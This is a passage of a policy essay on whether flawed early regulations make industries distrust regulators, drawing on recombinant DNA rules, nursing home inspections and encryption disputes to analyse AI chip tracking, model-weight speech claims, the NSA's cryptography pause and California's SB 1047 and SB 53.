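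The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research in the United States, had to turn the principles into detailed guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH director Donald Fredrickson at first knew little about the subject and later estimated that the controversy took a third to a half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978. NIH (1976) announced that from 23 June the guidelines would govern its own laboratories and everyone it funded.

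The guidelines matched precautions to the suspected danger. They set four laboratory levels, from P1, which required little more than ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed facility for the riskiest work. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH ruled out some experiments, such as those using genes for powerful toxins.

Evidence soon accumulated that the danger was smaller than people had feared. In one set of experiments, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), officials and scientists had concluded by 1978 that the guidelines were unnecessarily restrictive and needed a built-in means of revision.

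The lack of a revision procedure was probably a bigger problem than the guidelines' initial strictness. Without one, a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Some members of Congress also seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency, which made NIH more cautious. The first official revision took effect in January 1979, thirty months after the guidelines were issued, and NIH relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. The guidelines probably set research back by no more than two or three years.

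NIH's original 1976 guidelines were not clearly naive. Nobody knew then how dangerous the experiments were, and taking precautions against an unknown risk is different from believing something false. The case for calling them naive is stronger by 1978, when NIH was still applying rules that the evidence no longer supported.

Some scientists resented the episode. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 call for a pause, later regarded it as a mistake. But no lasting campaign against NIH followed, and the Congressional Research Service found that most companies had decided to comply even though the guidelines did not bind them. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses the history of these first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

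Scientists could hardly accuse NIH of not understanding the work, because they had asked for the precautions and helped to write them. They could also see NIH revise the rules as the evidence changed. But NIH also funded the research it regulated, which made others uneasy. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, warned against regulation by NIH.

The interest explanation predicts the same calm. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1976, and Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, was founded only that year. Most of the people bound by the guidelines were academics, who lost time rather than sales and needed NIH's money. They also had reason to prefer guidelines to the laws Congress was considering. The case doesn't show how an established industry would have reacted to equally strict rules from a regulator it respected.

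### What three well-known cases can show

People remember the interlock and the toilet seats because of the fights over them. Regulators have surely corrected many other mistakes without anyone outside the industry hearing about them. A list of famous failures leaves those out, so it cannot show how often a flawed first rule leads to lasting resistance.

A single counterexample would disprove the claim that overly strict first rules always leave lasting hostility, and the recombinant DNA guidelines come close to being one. The seat-belt interlock shows that a backlash can limit a regulator for decades. But the three cases also differ in who wrote the rule, whom it bound, what it cost and how soon someone corrected it. NIH revised its guidelines in under three years, while OSHA took seven to make its first large set of revocations. That could explain why scientists forgave NIH more readily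 than small businesses forgave OSHA, but so could several other differences.

### Trust in Australian nursing homes

Researchers can separate these influences better when one regulator deals with hundreds of similar organisations. In 1987 the Australian government took over nursing home inspections from the states and replaced the old rules with 31 standards for outcomes such as residents' health, privacy and safety. A team of at least two inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, rated it on every standard and discussed the ratings with the staff. Most homes had a second inspection 18 to 20 months later.

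Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) studied whether trust improves compliance or whether managers take advantage of it, using inspections of 410 nursing homes and interviews with their directors. They found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers believed they had been treated as trustworthy. They recommended that regulators start with dialogue and trust, and turn to punishment when a company abuses that trust.

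*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) used the same data to examine fairness more broadly, with a less encouraging result. Directors rated whether inspectors were consistent, impartial, respectful of rights, willing to listen and open to correction. The researchers combined the answers into a ten-point scale and compared it with each home's second score, allowing for its first. In the 192 homes with enough data, an extra point for fairness went with meeting 0.15 more standards, but the standard error was 0.20, so the true effect could easily have been zero.

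Two other things did predict improvement. Homes did better if the director felt that the inspectors had listened and that the director's arguments had influenced the process. They also did better if the inspectors reported using a lot of praise. Homes whose inspection team was one standard deviation above average for praise tended to meet about 1.5 more of the 31 standards. Inspectors may have praised homes that were already improving, although the researchers did adjust for each home's first score.

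Fair treatment mattered much more for directors' opinion of the regulator. Their opinion of the inspection programme had a correlation of 0.54 with the fairness scale (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), compared with 0.01 for their home's score at the first inspection and 0.15 at the second. Feeling unfairly treated apparently turned directors against the programme much more than a bad mark did. This supports the second step of the claim, in which the people a rule binds form a bad opinion of the regulator, but it also suggests that such an opinion doesn't necessarily change their behaviour.

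The study is less useful for judging whether technical mistakes cause distrust. Directors agreed with the inspectors on an average of 28.5 of the 31 ratings, so few had reason to think the inspectors were incompetent. Directors' level of agreement with the ratings was almost unrelated to their opinion of the programme, but this might not hold in an industry that thought its regulator was wrong about most things.

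Turnover among directors may limit how long distrust lasts. Of the 341 homes that had a second inspection, 103 (30 percent) had changed their director since the first, less than two years earlier. Any grievances that only those directors remembered left with them.

The evidence from these homes gave little support to the simplest version of the interest explanation either. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found no sign that homes complied more when their directors expected more likely or harsher penalties, though the chance of being caught seemed to matter somewhat. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) reports that compliance fell after visits from inspection teams that stigmatised homes for their failures. But these studies measured whether managers followed existing rules, not whether the industry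 fought the next rule, which is what the claim is about.

Companies that think a rule is pointless may also comply with it without serving its purpose. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) calls this ritualism, meaning that people go through the required procedures and lose sight of what they are for. After inspectors ordered one American nursing home to put goals in its residents' care plans, it wrote goals such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". The book compared nursing homes in three countries over about twenty years and concluded that gaming and ritualism were bigger problems than open defiance. If other industries behave the same way, counting lawsuits and lobbying campaigns will miss much of the damage a bad rule does.

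### When a policy creates its own opponents

Political scientists have more directly studied how a policy changes the politics that follow it, including the fight over the next rule. They call this "policy feedback". A pension scheme, for example, creates pensioners who will vote to defend it. In *Countermobilization* (2023), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines why some policies instead organise people against them. He argues that policies provoke a backlash when they impose losses, when their supporters overreach, or when they threaten arrangements people are strongly attached to.

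Technical error is not a separate cause in this theory, though an ignorant regulator is probably more likely to overreach. The theory fits the interlock well, because the device interfered with something millions of people did every day. It also fits OSHA's small employers, who faced new costs and could easily attack the agency's sillier rules. The recombinant DNA guidelines imposed smaller losses on fewer people, many of whom had helped design the guidelines.

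Patashnik's theory and the claim about naive rules predict different things when a rule is technically sound but expensive. If industries turn against regulators because of technical errors, such a rule should cause little lasting trouble, but if they do so because of losses, it can provoke as much opposition as a foolish rule. OSHA's record favours Patashnik's theory, since business fought the agency hardest when it was regulating lead and benzene, both of which can poison workers. It had been much easier to win business groups' approval by ending the rule about toilet seats.

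## How the encryption fights are used in disputes over AI rules

Most companies that cite the Clipper chip in arguments about AI never had to decide whether to use one, whereas the small employers who fought OSHA had dealt with its inspectors. The companies citing the chip may have learned from other people's experience, or they may have opposed a rule for another reason and then looked for a famous failure to compare it with. What a company had to lose and which versions of the rule it was willing to accept are better evidence of its reasons than its public statements.

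### Nvidia's version of the Clipper story

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. American export controls are meant to keep its best chips out of China, but smugglers get around them. *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled into China in 2024. In May 2025 lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored it, told Reuters that month that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

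Nvidia answered in August 2025 with a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a "kill switch", a control that lets someone disable a chip remotely, would be a gift to hackers. In a section on the "Clipper Chip debacle", the company wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system's software.

That describes Clipper poorly, because the chip's best-known flaw let users escape surveillance while keeping their strong encryption, which was a problem for investigators rather than for the chip's owner. The equivalent in a tracking system would be a smuggler making a chip in China appear to be somewhere else. This is a good reason to doubt that tracking would work, but Nvidia was arguing that built-in controls would endanger its customers. The 1997 report on key recovery would have supported that argument better,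 because it warned that any second route into a system attracts thieves.

Nvidia also had no grievance of its own from the escrow dispute. It was founded in April 1993, the month the White House announced Clipper, and it made graphics chips. But in 2025 it had a lot to lose. According to CPO Magazine, intense lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just won back permission to sell the H20, one of its less powerful AI chips, to China. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia's executives to ask whether the H20 contained tracking functions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Nvidia's statement appeared about a week later, in English and Chinese. In CPO Magazine's view, Nvidia was addressing American lawmakers at least as much as Chinese customers. It had a commercial reason to reject tracking with both audiences.

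If Nvidia does distrust American officials, it has more recent reasons. In October 2023, the officials banned the sale to China of chips that Nvidia had redesigned to meet limits set a year earlier. That would be a better example than Clipper of a first rule making a company distrust its regulator, but Nvidia didn't mention it in its statement.

### Locating a chip with a timed signal

The Chip Security Act would allow several ways of checking on chips, including inspections of data centres and certifications by the companies that control them. The most disputed method is a timed signal, or "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its internal private key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

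The method works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore, but the chip is really in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal from a server in Singapore has to travel 5,200 kilometres to reach the chip and return, which takes at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fibre. If the chip were in Singapore, the reply could arrive in one or two milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but they cannot make the signal arrive sooner. To fake a location in Singapore, they would have to extract the chip's private key and reply from a machine there. A congested network also delays replies from chips that haven't been moved, so a late reply is only a reason to look more closely.

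The Action Fund says this can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says engineers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a brief from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), concedes that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that anyone smuggling enough chips for a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of them.

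Clipper also put a secret key in every chip, but a copy of that key could be used to decrypt conversations. A location system's key only signs answers, and no copy has to leave the chip. A thief who extracted the key could lie about the chip's location but could not use the key to decrypt the chip's data.

| | Clipper chip | Timed signals under the Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| What officials could obtain | The content of calls | A report that a chip may have been diverted |
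| Who would hold the sensitive information | Two federal agencies | The companies |
| New hardware | Needed | Not needed |
| Participation | Voluntary | Exporters must use some approved method |

Nobody had to buy a Clipper chip, but the Chip Security Act would be compulsory for the exports it covers. This difference favours Nvidia, and supporters of the bill tend to leave it out.

The two sides in the argument over kill switches cite different passages. The Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes provides only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch". That would stop the Commerce Department from using this law to demand a kill switch, but would not ban kill switches. On the opposing side, Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create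 New Cyber Vulnerabilities* quotes the Senate version, which would have officials study "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone acquired illegally. That passage would require only a study, but together with Foster's remark it gave Nvidia some reason to worry about what might come after location checks.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also makes an argument that carries over well from the encryption debate. The same chips go into American military and government systems, so an attacker who broke the tracking mechanism might learn where those systems are. The Action Fund answers that Nvidia already collects more revealing data, such as power use and temperature, through secure channels. This reduces the added risk, though an attacker would still gain from compromising software that every exporter had to use.

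### What Nvidia was willing to build

In August 2025 Nvidia wrote that optional software features under the user's control "are not hardware backdoors", which left it room to offer such features. In December Reuters reported that the company had built one. Customers could choose to install software that monitored their chips and estimated each chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell, its newest generation of chips.

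The December software was consistent with the August statement and shows that Nvidia objected to making the technique compulsory, not to the technique itself. The difference matters for enforcement because smugglers will not install optional software that reveals their location.

The industry nevertheless kept questioning whether tracking was possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the proposed safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. Foster is also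 trying to pass the bill, but his account is plausible because Nvidia had already built something similar.

Another objection closely resembles the industry's case against escrow in the 1990s, that customers' distrust would hurt the companies selling the technology. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a mandate would make foreigners suspect the American government of controlling the technology, though it accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations. The Action Fund argues that tracking would help sales, because Washington could then allow more exports to countries it now worries about.

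The Clipper comparison has not stopped the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who favours stricter checks, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require tracking "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines and assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. The last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act was one of the three bills under consideration in November.

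Nvidia announced expanded export-control and national security programmes on 30 November, days before Huang was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). A company that refused on principle to help enforce export controls would be very unlikely to do that. Nvidia's sales already explain its position, and Clipper seems to have given the company a vivid way to argue for that position.

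### Whether model weights are speech

The encryption lawsuits could affect AI rules more directly than Clipper, because a court may have to follow the rulings in them. Some developers publish their models' weights and cannot recall the copies afterwards. If the government required a licence before publication, a developer could argue, as Bernstein did about his encryption program, that the government was requiring permission to speak.

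The federal appeals court in Junger's case protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning does not extend to weights, which work mainly as instructions for a machine. A programmer could read Bernstein's Snuffle and see his point about hash functions, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

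In a blog reply of the same title, Muffett called this "poppycock" and predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts, as campaigners once did with encryption code. A serious version of his objection is that researchers learn from weights by running them, altering them and measuring what changes. Publishing weights is one way they share results, even though nobody reads the numbers.

Other lawyers focus on what a model produces. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disagrees. It argues that if ChatGPT says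 Paul was the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI may disagree, so it is hard to say which person is expressing that opinion. The article accepts, however, that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On that view, officials could control the weights but not stop researchers from publishing a paper on how to train such a model. The State Department drew a similar line between book and disk in Karn's case. That line looked foolish because anyone could type in the code from the book. It makes more sense for weights, since a reader of the paper would still need the data, chips and money to train the model.

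In an October analysis for Lawfare, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) regards the question as unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Congress could start with a deadline for decisions and review by a court, both of which the export rules in Bernstein's case lacked. Regulators would then have to evaluate a model quickly and defend a refusal before a judge, possibly with secret evidence. These requirements might make a future licensing law weaker, but they would stem from a legal precedent that would apply even if every AI company trusted the government.

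The practical comparison with encryption works best for small open models. Anyone can copy them for almost nothing and run them on a laptop, and foreign developers offer good alternatives, as foreign firms did with DES. The comparison works less well for the largest models. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 trillion bytes, so just holding it in memory would require at least 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. A government that controls chips therefore has some influence over who can use a very large model, even after its weights are public.

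The government has much more influence over models whose weights remain private. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how the Biden administration's last export rule, in January 2025, covered the weights of closed models that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train, and how the Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect. Because the rule applied to closed weights, developers did not need a licence to publish theirs. In June 2026 the government went further and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Unlike PGP, these models could be withdrawn, because customers reached them through the company's servers.

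The reaction to that June order shows how people come to use the old cases. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, responded to the order by calling for lawsuits to establish that creating and using advanced AI is expression protected by the First Amendment. In the same post, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball urged people to move beyond "'code is speech' copium", or wishful thinking. He thought that argument, the best known from the 1990s, was not good enough.

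### The pause in code-breaking research

The NSA's dispute with AI companies in 2026 most closely repeats the conditions of the 1990s because it involves the same agency and the same subject. It began with the companies' own results. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks its researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected systems in use.

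More serious findings stayed private. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were progressing faster than they expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They told the NSA and the government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause.

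Reuters reported on 6 December that all three companies had paused their cryptography research, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said Google's research had stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had stopped. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) says the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

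The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December from two announcements that were hard to reconcile. The NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, but they said that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected and that they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

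The NSA is now considering stricter rules. Reuters' sources said people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that the agency might see any significant findings first. AI companies might also have to stop their customers from using models to find weaknesses in encryption. It isn't clear whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

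On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. In the 1990s, by contrast, Jim Bidzos of RSA spent years trying to overturn the government's encryption rules. But Altman also called encryption "a little bit of special case", so he may not support other controls on AI.

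The NSA's history with encryption evidently did not stop the companies from reporting their findings or pausing their work, which counts against the distrust explanation. Their cooperation fits the interest explanation well. RSA sold encryption and lost customers because of export limits, whereas AI companies earn little or nothing from breaking ciphers and depend on secure encryption to protect their own models. They also need the government's goodwill. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company facing that kind of review might agree to a pause without trusting the agency.

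Their cooperation has limits. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing ciphers as "best practice in cryptography". They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major industry figures and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. The proposed rules would burden companies much more than a pause of a few weeks has, because they employ cryptographers from all over the world and would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for Americans. If opposition grows as the NSA moves from a temporary request to a clearance rule, this added burden would be a better explanation than the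 agency's reputation, which will not have changed.

Researchers seem less willing to comply than their employers. Reuters' sources described frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers, who had to stop work just as weaknesses in long-standing ciphers were attracting attention. Some of the non-Americans feared that the government would classify their own work and forbid them to see it. Academics whose work the NSA tried to restrain in the late 1970s could take such complaints to the press. Most of the work is now happening inside a few companies, where an executive can end it by telling staff to stop.

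Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, made two objections that would have been familiar in 1993. He predicted that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He also questioned the NSA's motives, since the agency both protects American communications and breaks into other people's. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes him telling Reuters, "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." Neither objection is about technical incompetence. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

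The prediction about foreign companies suggests that the pause may rest on a false premise about availability. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. If Chinese developers are equally close in cryptography, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI may need until mid-2027 to replace their own vulnerable encryption, and most organisations will take longer. In that case, the pause could not hold back foreign discoveries until the replacements were finished. But the 90-day estimate is for models in general, and nobody outside China knows how much code-breaking research its companies are doing. The NSA may also simply want to keep American findings from being stolen while organisations change their systems, and a pause can help with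 that even if it doesn't slow Chinese research.

### Microsoft and licences

Microsoft is one of the few companies that took a prominent position in both periods. In the 1990s it helped lead the campaign against the encryption rules and stayed out of the key recovery alliance. In May 2023 it published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed that the government license the developers of the most capable AI models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft also wanted the law to require "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, so that people could stop the systems. In September 2023 its president, Brad Smith, testified in support of a Senate plan for AI licences.

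Staff turnover doesn't fully explain the change. Smith had joined Microsoft in 1993, the year of the Clipper announcement. The company's relations with the government had also been strained at times since then. In December 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, Smith compared government snooping to an "advanced persistent threat", a term security experts use for well-resourced hackers. If distrust of officials over encryption carried over to AI, Microsoft should have been among the last companies to propose that it need the government's permission.

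Microsoft's interests had changed more clearly. Key escrow threatened its sales abroad and offered it little in return. An AI licence would have been a burden too, but Microsoft had the lawyers, security staff and data centres to get one, and many smaller competitors did not. Critics accused Microsoft and OpenAI, in which it had invested billions of dollars, of trying to keep those competitors out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate for a licensing agency nine days before Microsoft published its plan.

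A defender of the distrust explanation could reply that Microsoft wanted a new agency, which would have had no track record to distrust. This is a fair point, and it suggests that a government may be able to escape a bad reputation by giving the job to a different agency. Supporting a general proposal also commits a company to little. Congress has never created the licensing system, so Microsoft has not had to show whether it would accept being refused a license.

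## How AI companies and investors responded to the first AI rules

Early AI rules date from 2023. California's governor vetoed one safety bill and signed a narrower one a year later, the federal government withdrew two rules in 2025, and the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the European Union's AI law. Many of the same companies were involved each time, so their conduct shows whether one flawed rule made them more resistant to the next.

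### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and required them to get an outside audit every year.

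The best technical objection was to the shutdown duty, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies releasing open models could not track what others changed or ensure that an off switch still worked. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, warned in Fortune (2024) that a kill switch would hold back students and academics who study such models. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood it, the latest version of the bill exempted models outside their developer's control.

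In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued instead that the shutdown duty applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer still controlled it. Legislators resolved the ambiguity in the text they passed at the end of August, which limited the duty to training and to models "controlled by a developer".

Andreessen Horowitz also compared kill switches to encryption backdoors because hackers could exploit them. That warning would be fair for a remote shutdown mechanism hidden in model files that other people run. A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't need such a mechanism because it can stop the service, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

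The computing threshold also drew criticism. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to the 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which set a limit so low by later standards that it would cover a modern smartphone. Its letter cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. If the largest models started at the threshold of 10^26 operations and kept growing at that rate, they would use about 69 times as much after three years, and a model at the threshold would no longer be unusually large. Mozilla and two publishers of open models, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, also told Wiener that his thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

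But the bill partly addressed this problem. It covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, a figure that would have risen with inflation. As computing became cheaper, a model that needed 10^26 operations would eventually have fallen below that cost and out of the law. A similar minimum price in a supercomputer rule would have kept the rule from covering phones. From 2027, a state agency would also have updated the computing threshold every year.

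The firm's evidence that the bill would burden startups was weaker. It pointed out that many startups had raised more than $100 million, but a company can raise that much without spending it all on training one model. The firm also counted at least three existing models, from Google, Meta and probably OpenAI, that used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a covered model (adapting it through further training). But those figures were for each model's entire training, so they did not show how many fine-tuned models the bill would apply to.

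Some objections were wrong. More than 130 founders signed a letter, circulated by the startup incubator Y Combinator, claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traces the claim to a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. The final version of the bill omitted that clause.

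### Who opposed SB 1047, and what they feared

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, though they had no earlier AI safety law to resent. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth campaign group that cosponsored the bill, told The Markup that the companies were really afraid of being liable for harm, because "liability is alien to tech". Gandhi supported the bill, but this explanation fits Meta's argument that developers would stop publishing models if they could be held responsible for everything others did with them.

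Publishers of open models had a stronger case than companies that kept their weights private, because only the companies can watch how customers use their models and block dangerous ones. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, so lost sales don't explain its position. *Open Letter*, by Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill on the ground that it would stifle open-source AI. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor, was first on its list of 228 signatories. He had also co-founded Databricks, a company built on open-source software, so he had both an academic and a commercial reason to object.

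Stoica told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese developers took the lead anyway. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, compared benchmark scores and ranked a Chinese model first among models with downloadable weights.

The frontier developers' positions are harder to explain by cost alone. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It noted that the required safety plans resembled those that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted voluntarily. So the three companies faced similar costs, at least for that part of the bill. Yet OpenAI said the bill could "stifle innovation", according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has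 divided the tech world* (2024), and Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

The companies' views of the danger differed more than their costs did. Anthropic warned in its letter that serious misuse could be possible within one to three years. The researchers who supported the bill were also worried about the next generation of models. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". A company that expects a catastrophe soon should accept more trouble to prevent it than one that thinks it is remote.

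Anthropic also made an argument very close to the claim that technically naive rules breed lasting resistance. It wrote that one of the worst things that could happen to the field would be for people to associate preventing catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules". It thought SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because supporters had recognised this problem too late.

Legislators limited the shutdown duty and dropped a proposed regulatory division that Anthropic disliked, but the business lobby still opposed the bill. In late August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. The Chamber and its allies wanted a national approach instead, so the remaining opposition was not mainly about the mistakes legislators had corrected.

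### What survived in SB 53

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted".

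Newsom then appointed a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Li had been one of the best-known critics of SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report found growing evidence for some severe risks and recommended more openness about companies' safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

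The table compares SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, with SB 53, as given in the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and the summary in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, plus expensive fine-tuned versions | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
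| Companies with the heaviest duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one that takes reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Write, follow and publish one, with the company choosing its methods |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty |
| Release | Illegal if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Legal, but the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments |
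| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part in testing |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None; reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
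| Cloud companies | Identify customers who could train a covered model | No duty |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier developers | Anthropic cautiously in favour; Google, Meta and OpenAI against | Anthropic in favour; none on the official list of opponents |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Against | Against |

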